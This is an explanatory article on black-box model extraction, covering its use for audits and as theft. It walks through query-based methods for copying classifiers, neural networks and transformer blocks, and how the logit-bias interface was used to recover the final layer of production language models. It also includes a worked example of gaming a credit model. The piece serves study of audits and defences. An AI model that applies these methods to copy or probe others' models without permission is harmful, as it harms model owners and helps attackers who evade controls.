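# Black-box model extraction as an audit method and a security threat

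## What it means to query a closed model, and who does it

Model extraction means using a machine-learning model's answers to recover its parameters or copy its behaviour. A model is a function that takes an input, such as a loan application or a question in plain English, and returns an output, such as a probability of repayment or a paragraph of text. The parameters are the numbers inside the function that training sets. Many companies keep the parameters secret and offer only the answers. But the answers carry information about the parameters, so anyone who can send inputs can learn something about the model and, with enough answers, build a working copy, called a surrogate. Auditors use extraction to check systems whose owners will not open them to inspection. Competitors use it to get a capability without paying to develop it, and attackers use it to practise their attacks.

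Querying a closed model involves an owner, a deployed model (the target), an interface, and an outsider who sends inputs through the interface and records the outputs. For large language models, *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the interface as a gateway that authenticates callers, limits how often they can call, applies content rules, returns text and sometimes probabilities, and bills by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Customers can observe the model only through this interface. Sometimes they go through a reseller that claims to pass their queries to a well-known model, and the paper points out that they cannot verify this claim without some additional mechanism.

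### The query loop

An outsider who queries a model with a purpose works in a loop, choosing some inputs, recording the answers, fitting or computing something from all the answers so far, and using the result to choose the next inputs. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used a version they called adaptive retraining, which divides a budget of m queries equally over r rounds. In the first round, the outsider sends m/r random inputs and trains a surrogate on the answers. In each later round, the outsider sends m/r inputs near the surrogate's decision boundary, where the surrogate is least certain of the target's answer, and retrains it. This is a form of active learning, which machine-learning researchers had already developed to reduce human labelling. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, explain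 that in extraction the target supplies the labels instead of a human expert.

An auditor can run the same loop to estimate a property of the model. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), the auditor starts with a pool of cases drawn from the population that the system serves, and queries the cases that are most informative about one property, such as the difference in approval rates between groups. After each answer, the auditor updates an estimate of that property and a description of where in the input space the disparity is larger. The auditor doesn't have to build a copy of the model, although some auditing methods do build one and use it to measure the property. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a copier runs the loop on a language model,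 by writing prompts, collecting the outputs, and training a surrogate to match them as closely as possible.

People run the loop for different reasons. An auditor wants a defensible measurement, for example for the bias audits that New York City requires of automated hiring tools, while a competitor wants a product. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a routine and legitimate method when laboratories apply it to their own models. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls adversarial distillation. An ordinary customer can also have a motive if the owner charges per answer, because a customer who expects to need many answers saves money by extracting the model first and running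 the copy for free.

Attackers mostly want the copy as a tool. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, writes that extraction is "often not an end goal but a step toward other attacks", and RAND's *Model Extraction* describes attackers searching stolen models for weaknesses before they attack the original. An attacker who has copied a spam or fraud filter can test messages against the copy without the owner noticing. Tramèr and colleagues measured the savings in queries on a model that recognises the faces of 40 people. An earlier attack, which reconstructs recognisable faces from the model's answers, needed about 20,600 queries per face, or some 800,000 for all 40. Their own attack used 41,216 queries to make a close copy, then reconstructed all 40 faces from it offline.

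The owner's logs record inputs, accounts and times, but not why the queries were sent. An auditor who chooses queries efficiently will often choose the same ones as someone trying to steal the model. The risk of theft therefore gives owners a real reason to restrict audits, but it also gives a credible excuse to owners who fear what an audit would find.

### Degrees of access

Black-box access lets someone send inputs to a model and see its outputs, and nothing else. White-box access lets them inspect or run computations on the model's parameters and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Grey-box access falls between the two, adding to black-box access some extras such as output probabilities, visible reasoning, a version of the model without safeguards, or internal documents.

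Other sources draw these lines differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts visible reasoning and "helpful-only" models (variants without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests) as black-box, because the evaluator still only queries the model and reads its output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) puts documents, source code and training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. NIST classifies attacks by what the attacker knows, so an attack by someone who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters is gray-box. The broad definition of gray-box is convenient for comparing audits with theft, because each extra kind of access or information makes queries more informative or easier to aim, whoever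 sends them, and an owner can grant or withhold each one separately. Under that definition, much of the work published as "black-box" is gray-box, including the attacks of Tramèr and colleagues, the most successful of which relied on probabilities.

Casper and colleagues tabulate how greater access lets an evaluator do more. With queries alone, an evaluator can run test sets, try attacks by hand, and search automatically for inputs that produce failures. If the model also returns probabilities, the evaluator can use them to guide that search. Tracing a behaviour to the model's internal mechanisms takes white-box access, or what they call de facto white-box access, which lets the evaluator run arbitrary computations on the model but not copy its parameters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third-party access to the most advanced models is often limited to a black-box interface and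 depends on the developer's discretion. An auditor limited to that interface starts with roughly the same access as someone trying to steal the model.

### Same function, same answers, or same skill

The most literal aim, a copy with the same parameters, is out of reach for many neural networks, however many queries the outsider sends. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) explain why in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, using the common ReLU network, in which each unit passes on its input if positive and otherwise passes on zero. If the weights and bias feeding into one unit are multiplied by a positive number c, and the weights on its output are divided by c, the parameters change but the network's answers stay the same. No set of answers can therefore show which version the owner holds. They then define three aims that do make sense, described here with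 f for the target and g for the surrogate.

- Functional equivalence: g(x) = f(x) for every possible input x.
- Fidelity: g(x) = f(x) with the highest possible probability when x comes from some stated distribution of inputs. The surrogate should reproduce the target's mistakes as well as its correct answers.
- Task accuracy: g(x) = y with the highest possible probability, where y is the true answer. Agreement with the target does not matter.

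A surrogate cannot have both fidelity and accuracy in cases where the target is wrong. If the target is right in 90% of cases and the surrogate in 95%, the two must disagree in at least 5%. The extra accuracy suits a thief who wants to sell predictions, but it can mislead an auditor, because the target's mistakes may be what the audit is meant to find. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses creditworthy people from one district. A surrogate that has learned the true repayment pattern would approve them, and an auditor who measured the surrogate would report less bias than the applicants face.

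A thief who plans to resell the copy needs only accuracy, which Jagielski and colleagues regard as the easiest of these goals. An auditor who works through a surrogate needs fidelity, and so does an attacker on reconnaissance, because inputs built to fool the copy fool the original more often when the two closely agree. This complicates any attempt to permit the auditor's kind of copying and forbid the attacker's, since both have the same technical target.

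The distribution used to define fidelity matters especially to auditors. A surrogate that agrees with the target on 99% of applicants can still be unreliable for a small group. If the group makes up 5% of applicants and contains all the disagreements, the surrogate disagrees with the target on a fifth of its members. An auditor who wants to compare groups therefore has to check fidelity in each. A functionally equivalent copy avoids this problem because it has perfect fidelity under every distribution, and such a copy is attainable for simple models.

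### What Tramèr and colleagues extracted in 2016

By the mid-2010s Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, BigML, were offering or preparing services that trained a model on a customer's data and then answered prediction queries. Some of them let the customer charge others for the answers. Tramèr and colleagues saw a tension between the public query interface and the supposed confidentiality of the model and its training data. Oliynyk and colleagues found work on model stealing from as early as 2005, though most of the literature dates from 2016 onwards. The commercial services were a new setting for this work, in which interfaces returned precise confidence values (the probability the model assigns to its answer) as well as a decision.

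Those values made the simplest models very cheap to copy. For logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, an outsider needs one more query than the model has input features, regardless of how much data the owner used for training. Tramèr and colleagues extracted such models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which cost less than ten cents at Google's minimum price of $0.50 per thousand queries.

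Decision trees took more work to extract. A tree sends each input through a series of tests on its features until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, which carries a decision and a confidence value. The attack used that pair as an approximate identifier for the leaf. It changed one feature at a time and found the thresholds at which the tree splits by checking when the pair changed. It needed fewer queries when the service accepted inputs with some features left blank. For a tree built on a public data set of German credit applicants, that option reduced the number of queries from 1,722 to 1,150.

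| Service | Model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records of adults | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit applicants | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on steak preferences | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

All four copies matched their targets on every input tested, but Tramèr and colleagues had trained those targets themselves, in their own accounts and on public data. For BigML, they read the number, type and range of the features from the service's public gallery. Where Amazon's documentation did not describe how the service prepared its inputs, they guessed, and took a successful extraction as confirmation. The results are good evidence about the interfaces, but weaker evidence about a lender who hides the list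 of features and answers only through an application form. They also tested the obvious remedy of withholding the confidence values. The attack still worked, though for some models it needed up to a hundred times as many queries.

In August 2026 the USENIX Security Symposium gave the paper its Test of Time Award. Co-author Thomas Ristenpart said in the University of Toronto's *Thomas Ristenpart receives USENIX Security Test of Time Award* that companies designing chat interfaces for proprietary models now face the same problem, and that hardening these interfaces remains a challenge.

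### A credit model in three queries

The one-more-than-the-features rule is easy to see in a small case. A lender scores applicants on income, x1, and debt, x2, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The model returns the probability of repayment

p = sigmoid(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The outsider knows this form but not the weights w1 and w2 or the constant b. Taking the log-odds of an answer p, ln(p / (1 − p)), undoes the sigmoid and leaves the sum inside it, so each answer gives a linear equation in w1, w2 and b.

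| Input (x1, x2) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8808 | 2.0 | w1 + b = 2.0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 | w2 + b = −1.5 |

Hence the model's only parameters are b = 0.5, w1 = 1.5 and w2 = −2.0, give or take a few ten-thousandths from rounding. A model with d features has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 queries are enough to recover it, provided that no input's equation follows from the others. One more query is a useful check. For the input (1, 1), the recovered model predicts log-odds of 0 and a probability of 0.5, and any other answer would mean that the outsider had assumed the wrong form for the model.

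The auditor can now use the copy without querying the lender's model again. If the lender approves everyone with a probability above 0.5, an applicant's debt must be below 0.25 + 0.75 × income. The lender refuses applicants with the lowest income if their debt is 0.25 or more, and approves those with the highest income at any debt below the maximum. The parity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of favourable decisions. Ajarra and Basu stress that it depends on the population as well as on the model, so the auditor also needs a realistic sample of applicants from each group. The auditor then runs the copy on the sample and counts the favourable decisions in each group.

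A thief who has the same three numbers can use them to sell scores. An applicant with an income of 0.2 and a debt of 0.5, refused at a probability of 0.45, can use the numbers to work out that hiding slightly more than 0.1 of the debt would get the application approved.

This depends on the lender returning probabilities. If the interface returned only "approved" or "refused", the same three queries would show that (0, 0) and (1, 0) lie on one side of the line and (0, 1) on the other. Infinitely many combinations of w1, w2 and b fit that result.

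## How many queries it takes to copy a model

Each new "approved" or "refused" from the lender rules out some of the remaining candidate models. The query complexity of a model is the number of queries an outsider needs to copy it to a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. It ranges from about ten queries for the simplest rules to more than a hundred billion for a small neural network that returns only labels.

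### Choosing the questions

Learning theorists studied this problem long before companies sold predictions online. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) examines how a learner can identify an unknown set by questioning an oracle. In a membership query, the learner names one item and asks whether it belongs to the set. A lender's interface that returns only decisions answers membership queries about the set of people the lender would approve. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole set, and the oracle either confirms it or returns an item that the proposal gets wrong.

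The learner keeps track of the version space, which is the set of hypotheses that agree with every answer so far. If each answer removes half of the version space, about 20 answers are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million. Angluin describes a way to do this with equivalence queries. For each item, the learner proposes the answer that most of the remaining hypotheses give, so any counterexample rules out at least half of them. Membership queries can be far less efficient. If the unknown set holds a single string of 20 binary digits, each "no" removes only one candidate, and the learner may need 2^20 − 1 queries, just over a million. An auditor looking for one secret input that makes a model misbehave has the same problem, and can't avoid it by choosing queries more cleverly.

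Commercial interfaces don't answer equivalence queries, but Angluin pointed out that random checks can substitute for them. If the surrogate disagrees with the target on more than 1% of inputs, the chance that 300 random inputs show no disagreement is below 0.99^300, or 4.9%. An outsider who sees 300 agreements in a row can therefore be 95% confident that the surrogate has a fidelity of at least 99% on the distribution those inputs were drawn from. This check takes 300 queries however large the target is, though building the surrogate may take many more.

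A model with a single threshold shows how much an outsider can gain by choosing queries. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of at least t, where t lies between 0 and 1. Asking about a score of 0.5 halves the range that can contain t, and asking about the midpoint of the remaining range halves it again. After 10 queries the range is 1/1,024 wide, so the outsider knows t to within 0.001. A second outsider has only the decisions on m applicants with random scores, and uses the lowest approved score as the estimate of t. That estimate is off by more than 0.001 if no applicant's score fell in the 0.001 just above t, which happens with probability 0.999^m. The probability drops below 5% only when m reaches 2,995, so 95% confidence takes about 3,000 labelled applicants. For three more decimal places, the first outsider needs 10 more queries and the second needs about 3 million applicants.

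### When choosing does not help

Bisection works because thresholds are a very orderly family. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) uses the star number to measure how far other families fall short of this. The star number is the largest s for which there are s inputs and a reference classifier such that, for each input, some other classifier in the family disagrees with the reference on that input but agrees with it on the other s − 1. If the target is the reference classifier, the outsider has to query all s inputs, because skipping any one of them leaves another classifier that also fits the answers.

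For thresholds the star number is 2, since only the nearest input on either side of t can change its label alone. For two features and a straight-line boundary it is infinite. If 100 applicants lie on a circle, one line can separate any single applicant from the other 99, and another line can miss the circle altogether. If the lender approves all 100, the outsider can be sure of this only after asking about each of them. If the lender instead approves scores inside some interval at least 0.1 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1, the star number is between 20 and 22.

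Hanneke and Yang prove that, for a family with infinitely many members, noiseless answers and an error rate of at most ε, the number of queries lies between

max{ min(s, 1/ε), d, log(1/ε) } and min{ s, d/ε, s·d / log s } · log(1/ε),

leaving out constant factors. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For thresholds both ends are of the order of log(1/ε), which is bisection again. When s is infinite the lower end is at least 1/ε, so an error rate of 1% takes something like 100 queries or more, and choosing them saves little over taking them at random. Ajarra and Basu adapt the star number to comparisons between groups, to get bounds for audits.

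These bounds are for the worst-case target and population, and they assume that the outsider picks queries from a pool of existing cases. An outsider who can invent inputs can copy a straight-line boundary in a few dozen queries. An applicant with an enormous income and debt and a second applicant with both signs reversed will nearly always fall on opposite sides of the line. Bisecting between them finds a point on the line, and two such points determine it. This method fails if the interface rejects values such as an income of minus ten million, or if an auditor has promised to send only realistic applications. Nearly all the neural network results below assume that the interface accepts any numbers.

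### Bends that reveal weights

Neural networks are a far more varied family of models, but those built from ReLU units have a regular structure that helps with extraction. Each unit computes max(0, w·x + b), so the network's output is piecewise linear, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. Suppose one unit contributes 2·max(0, 3x1 − x2 − 1) to the output and the other units' contributions are unknown. An outsider who sees the raw output can recover that unit as follows.

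1. Hold x2 at 0, raise x1, and estimate the slope of the output at both ends of the path from pairs of nearby inputs. If the slopes differ, there is a bend between them, and repeated halving finds it at x1 = 1/3.
2. Measure the slope in each input direction just before the bend and just after it. The other units contribute the same amount on both sides, so they cancel in the difference, which comes out as (6, −2).
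3. The difference is proportional to the unit's weights (3, −1). The overall scale stays unknown, but it makes no difference to the answers. The position of the bend gives the bias: 3 × 1/3 + b = 0, so b = −1.

Finding the sign takes more work, because a unit that contributes 2·max(0, −3x1 + x2 + 1) switches off where the first one switches on and produces the same change in slope. Cryptographers therefore first extract each unit's "signature", its weights up to scale and sign, and then determine the signs. Once they know the first layer, they can compute its output for any input, treat that output as the input to the second layer, and repeat the process layer by layer.

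It had been clear for some time that a network's answers contain enough information to copy it. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) traces the question to a 1994 proof by Fefferman, who showed that the outputs of a network with sigmoid units determine its architecture and weights up to trivial equivalences. How many queries and how much computing a copy would take remained open. At the CRYPTO conference in 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters in 2^21.5 queries (about 3 million, or 30 per parameter) and less than an hour of computing. But the time their method took to find the signs of the weights grew exponentially with the number of units, which limited it to small networks of at most about three layers.

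*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), by Canales-Martínez and colleagues, removed the exponential step, so that both queries and time grow only as a fixed power of the network's size. The paper demonstrated the method on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters. Liu and colleagues point out that the experiment started from signatures that were assumed to have been extracted already by an earlier method, and that in practice the earlier method failed beyond the third layer. Even so, people often cite this as the size of network that an outsider can steal.

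Liu and colleagues found two reasons for the failure. In deeper layers many units are off at any given bend, so the equations contain too little information to determine the weights. Bends from later layers also look like bends in the layer under attack. After fixing both problems, they reported the first end-to-end extraction in polynomial time, on networks with eight layers of eight units. The copies had a relative error of at most 0.00036 on 73% of the input space. The deepest ReLU network completely extracted from raw outputs is therefore much deeper than in 2020, but much narrower than the figure of 1.2 million parameters suggests.

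### With labels only

If the interface returns only a label, the outsider can't measure slopes but can still find the decision boundary, where the label changes. This boundary also consists of flat pieces, and it bends where it crosses the surface on which some unit switches. The outsider finds a point on the boundary by bisecting between two inputs with different labels, works out the boundary's tilt with a further search in each input direction, and follows the boundary until the tilt changes. Each crossing gives partial information about one unit, so the outsider collects many, works out which belong to the same unit, and solves for that unit's weights.

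*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack of this type, which extracted a network with 100,000 parameters in several hours on a single processor core. According to *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024), the demonstrations used at most four hidden units, so nearly all of the parameters must have been weights on a very wide input. The earlier attack also took exponential time and worked only on networks that choose between two classes. The attack in the later paper needs polynomially many queries and polynomial time.

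Two later papers qualify that claim. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, study units that are almost always on. An outsider can recover a unit directly only by finding an input where it switches on or off, and some units in deep networks switch so rarely that this takes exponentially many queries. If the copy omits such a unit, the layers after it will be wrong. They instead infer the unit's weights from bends in the next layer, which gives a copy that is correct as long as the unit stays on.

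The other problem was computing time. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 2024 demonstration left out the time needed to sort crossings by unit, which the 2024 paper put at weeks. Sorting 2,000 crossings would take 847 hours with the old method and takes about a minute with the new one. Chen, Tang and colleagues then extracted the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, in 12.65 hours.

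*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) presented the first complete label-only attack on deep networks trained on data. The attack copied digit and clothing classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. It found the signs without extra queries by reusing the crossings it had already collected. Each crossing took roughly 265,000 queries to collect, and the attack collected 20,000 crossings for a four-layer network and 400,000 for a six-layer one.

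| Attack | What the outsider sees | What was copied | Queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020 | Raw output | Network with 100,000 parameters | 3 million | 30 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Label | Convolutional layers of LeNet-5, about 2,550 weights | 2.1 billion | 820,000 |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Label | Four hidden layers, 13,546 parameters | 5.3 billion | 390,000 |
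| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Label | Six hidden layers, 14,090 parameters | 106 billion | 7.5 million |

At Google's 2016 price of 50 cents per thousand queries, copying the model in the first row would cost about $1,500 and the one in the last row about $53 million, for a digit classifier small enough to train on a laptop. The copies agreed with their targets on 98.5% to 100% of test inputs, but those inputs were random noise, not pictures of digits or clothes. An auditor would also want to know how often they agree on realistic inputs.

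All of these attacks also assume that the architecture is known. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) points out that the polynomial-time attacks further rely on small or simple networks and on targets that compute with high precision, typically 64 bits, whereas its own convolutional targets use 16 bits. Recent work has begun to relax the assumptions about architecture and precision. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses convolutional networks whose architecture the outsider doesn't know, and the newest work on transformers deals with low precision.

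### Pieces of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. The feed-forward part often uses smooth units, which have no sharp bends. The attack in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) uses curvature instead of bends, and it recovered the structure of one feed-forward part in a small four-block model with 8,193 queries. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) analyses how an outsider can learn the weights of the attention part from chosen inputs, in a setting that is described in the paper as "somewhat simplified" and without immediate implications.

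The largest complete extraction so far dates from December 3, 2026. Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovered a whole block with up to 1,049,088 parameters, including its eight attention heads. This is difficult because the outsider sees only the combined output, after the feed-forward part has processed the output of the unknown attention part. They start by making the last token a vector of zeros. Every attention score is then zero, so each head gives equal weight to all the tokens regardless of its secret weights, and the outsider can measure the heads' combined effect. They then extract the feed-forward part, followed by the separate heads, and finally adjust everything together to match the observed outputs.

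Copying the models took 0.26 to 0.47 queries per parameter, which was possible because each answer was a vector of 256 numbers. When the target models computed in 64-bit arithmetic, the copies were accurate to about 15 digits. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the relative error was still below 1%.

These results are far from copying a commercial language model. Zheng and colleagues used a synthetic block whose architecture they knew, sent it arbitrary vectors of real numbers and read its output vector directly. A customer of a commercial model can send only tokens, gets back tokens and perhaps a few probabilities, and cannot see what passes between the model's dozens of blocks. Lin and colleagues' method handles several blocks at once, but it needs the output at every token position, and they tested it on small synthetic models with 128-bit arithmetic.

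### The last layer of a language model

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that one layer of a commercial language model could be extracted. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe that work as a qualitative leap over earlier attacks in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*. Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

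The weakness is a matter of linear algebra. A language model turns a prompt into a hidden vector g with h numbers, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get one logit, or raw score, for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary:

z = W·g, where W has V rows and h columns.

V is usually much larger than h. Every logit vector z has V entries but is a combination of the h columns of W, so all the logit vectors the model can produce lie in a space with only h dimensions. With three tokens and h = 2, for instance, they would all lie on one plane through the origin.

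Suppose that h = 4,096 and V = 100,000, and that the outsider doesn't know h. The outsider sends 5,000 varied prompts and puts the logit vectors side by side in a matrix with 100,000 rows and 5,000 columns. The rank of this matrix (the number of independent directions among its columns) is 4,096, whereas unrelated vectors would give a rank of 5,000. Because rounding adds small errors that obscure the exact rank, the outsider computes the singular values, which measure how much the data vary in each direction, and looks for a sudden drop, which comes after the 4,096th. With only 3,000 prompts, the rank would be 3,000 and would show only that h is at least that large. The outsider doesn't need complete vectors to find h, because the scores of 5,000 tokens would give the same rank.

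The outsider can recover W from the directions, but only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible h-by-h matrix A, because a model with final layer W·A and hidden vectors A^(−1)·g gives exactly the same logits as the original. W has 409.6 million entries and A has 16.8 million. In a model with 7 billion parameters, W would be about 6% of the total. The outsider does not recover the rest of the network, which computes g from the prompt.

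Interfaces at the time returned log-probabilities for only a few top tokens, but OpenAI's also let customers raise the score of any token they chose. An outsider could assemble the full vector by raising different tokens to the top in turn and correcting for the added score. Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its whole final layer would cost under $2,000. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that model's width at about 4,096, for under $1,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to make the attack harder, so these prices no longer apply.

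Finlayson and colleagues also pointed out that auditors can use the h-dimensional space as a signature of the model, because a different final layer almost certainly produces a different space. An auditor who has recorded the space can later check whether a new logit vector still lies inside it. If it doesn't, the provider has changed the final layer or swapped the model. If the vector for a repeated prompt has changed but still lies in the old space, the final layer is the same and the change is earlier, in other weights or in hidden instructions. Unannounced changes matter because an audit's findings apply only to the model tested. The fix that stopped attackers from extracting the final layer also made this check harder.

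### Learning the whole model, in theory

The same idea extends from single tokens to whole texts. Suppose a table has a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible continuation, and each entry is the probability that the model follows that beginning with that continuation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the table has 10^50 columns for ten-token continuations alone. But if it has a low rank r, each row is a combination of the same r basic rows, so r numbers capture everything about a beginning that affects what follows. An outsider could then learn the model by finding those basic rows and the rule that updates the r numbers after each token.

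Liu and Moitra proved in 2025 that an outsider can copy any low-rank language model in polynomial time using conditional queries, which means choosing the beginning of a text and learning how the model would continue it. Modern language models need not meet the rank condition exactly, so Ajarra and Basu read too much into the theorem when they cite it as evidence that companies offering language models through an interface are highly vulnerable. According to Nie and colleagues, Golowich and colleagues found in the same year that the table of log-probabilities has approximately low rank in actual language models, and proved that an outsider can learn any model with this property in polynomial time.

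The proof assumes that the outsider sees the probability of every token in the vocabulary, whereas most commercial interfaces show 5 or 20 at most. "Polynomial" describes how the number of steps grows, and that number can still be very large. An algorithm that took r^4 steps would need about 280 trillion of them for a rank r of 4,096, and the outsider would run out of queries to a paid service before any other resource. The results still matter in the long run because they show that large language models can, in principle, be learned from their answers.

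### What the attacker already had

People who copy models in practice mostly train a surrogate on the target's answers rather than try to recover its exact parameters. Papers on such attacks often report good copies from modest numbers of queries. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that much of this success comes from data the attacker already had. The usual experiment gives the attacker thousands of unlabelled examples similar to the target's training data. An attacker with such examples needs only labels to train a model, and could buy those from human workers.

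They tested this on two target models, giving the attacker part of each target's training data without the labels. One target sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, and the other judged how pairs of sentences from the MNLI collection relate to each other.

| Share of the training data | Surrogate's accuracy, photographs | Surrogate's accuracy, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
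| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Target itself | 95.54% | 83.64% |

Training on the true labels gave about the same accuracy as training on the target's labels, so the copy gained little from the target beyond labels for its training data.

A small example in the paper shows why knowing the data matters so much. Suppose the target separates two classes by a straight line through the origin, and only inputs between 20 and 80 ever occur in practice. The line has one parameter, which an attacker can estimate from two data points. If the target behaves differently outside that range, with two more line segments on each side, an attacker who doesn't know which range matters must estimate nine parameters, which takes at least 10 points. Shafran and colleagues applied the same idea to real classifiers by making them give plausible but false answers to unfamiliar inputs, and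 found that copying them took more queries and produced worse copies.

The objection is strong against a thief who wants a cheap classifier, but it concerns only task accuracy, and Shafran and colleagues explicitly set aside attacks that aim for an exact copy. An auditor can't replace the target with human workers, because workers can judge who deserves a loan but don't know whom this lender would refuse. The economics also depend on the price of a label. Labelling a photograph as a cat costs very little, while a worked solution to a hard mathematical problem can take an expert hours, so a language model that supplies them is a very valuable source of labels.

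Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, partly answer this objection. They tried 180 attack configurations against each of three photograph classifiers, using only labels and at most 45,000 queries. One group of attacks used pictures from an image generator instead of real photographs, and still worked with fewer queries than the target had training examples. Earlier attacks without real data had needed about a hundred times as many queries. But the image generator had learned from a vast number of pictures, and some of the surrogates started from a network trained on another large collection. The attacks still depended on prior knowledge, though in a form that anyone can download, which weakens the economic side of the objection more than the scientific side.

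They also found that surrogates reproduced the target's correct answers much better than its mistakes, and so reached higher fidelity when the target was more accurate. This should worry auditors, who need the surrogate to reproduce the mistakes too.

Query counts from different papers are hard to compare unless the attacks had the same attacker's data, available outputs and measure of success. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) collected 97 papers on copying the behaviour of models and examined the 47 that target image classifiers. Few of these papers stated what the attacker was supposed to know and be able to do, and some that did then tested something else. Only a small fraction of the attacks were similar enough in data, outputs and measure of success to be compared with one another.

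Researchers disagree about how to scale query counts to the size of the task. Some divide the number of queries by the number of parameters in the target model, while *Attackers Can Do Better* proposes dividing by the number of examples it was trained on. For a classifier with 21 million parameters trained on 50,000 photographs, 45,000 queries is about 0.002 per parameter, which looks small, but 0.9 per training example, which is nearly as much labelling as the owner did.

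## What different kinds of output reveal

The number of queries needed for extraction also depends on what each answer contains. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attacks that use explanations, points out that researchers use "black-box" both for interfaces that return only a decision and for ones that also return the exact sensitivity of the output to every input.

A rough way to compare outputs is to count bits. A yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit, and a probability with four decimals carries about 13. A full set of logits for 100,000 tokens, at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 million bits. That falls to about 65,000 bits if the outsider already knows that all the vectors lie in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A generated answer of 300 tokens carries at most about 5,000 bits. Generated text therefore carries far fewer bits than logits, but it was the most useful output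 for copying a skill in the best available comparison.

### What top-K scores leave open

Interfaces that show scores usually show them for only the K most likely next tokens. Nie and colleagues worked out in May 2026 how much uncertainty one such answer leaves. Suppose the outsider sees the logits of the top K tokens, and M other tokens stay hidden. No hidden logit can exceed the smallest visible one, t, but the outsider knows nothing else about them, so many probability distributions fit the answer. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of tokens. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. The diameter, which is the greatest distance between any two distributions that fit, is

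U = M·exp(t) / (Z + M·exp(t)),

where Z is the sum of the exponentiated visible logits.

The proof begins with the visible logits, which fix the ratios between the visible tokens' probabilities. The outsider therefore lacks only the hidden tokens' total probability and its division among them. That total is close to 0 if the hidden logits are all extremely low, and it reaches its maximum, U, if they all equal t. If two possible distributions have hidden totals g and h, their absolute differences in probability add up to |g − h| over the visible tokens and at most g + h over the hidden ones. The total-variation distance is half of this sum, so it is at most the larger of g and h, which cannot exceed U. The distribution with no hidden probability and the one that spreads U evenly over the hidden tokens are exactly U apart.

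For example, suppose the visible logits are 8 and 3, and 1,000 tokens are hidden. Then exp(8) is about 2,981 and exp(3) about 20.1, so Z is about 3,001 and M·exp(t) about 20,086. U is 20,086 / 23,087, or 0.87. The top token has a probability of 99.3% if the hidden tokens have zero probability, but only 12.9% if every hidden token has the same logit as the second token.

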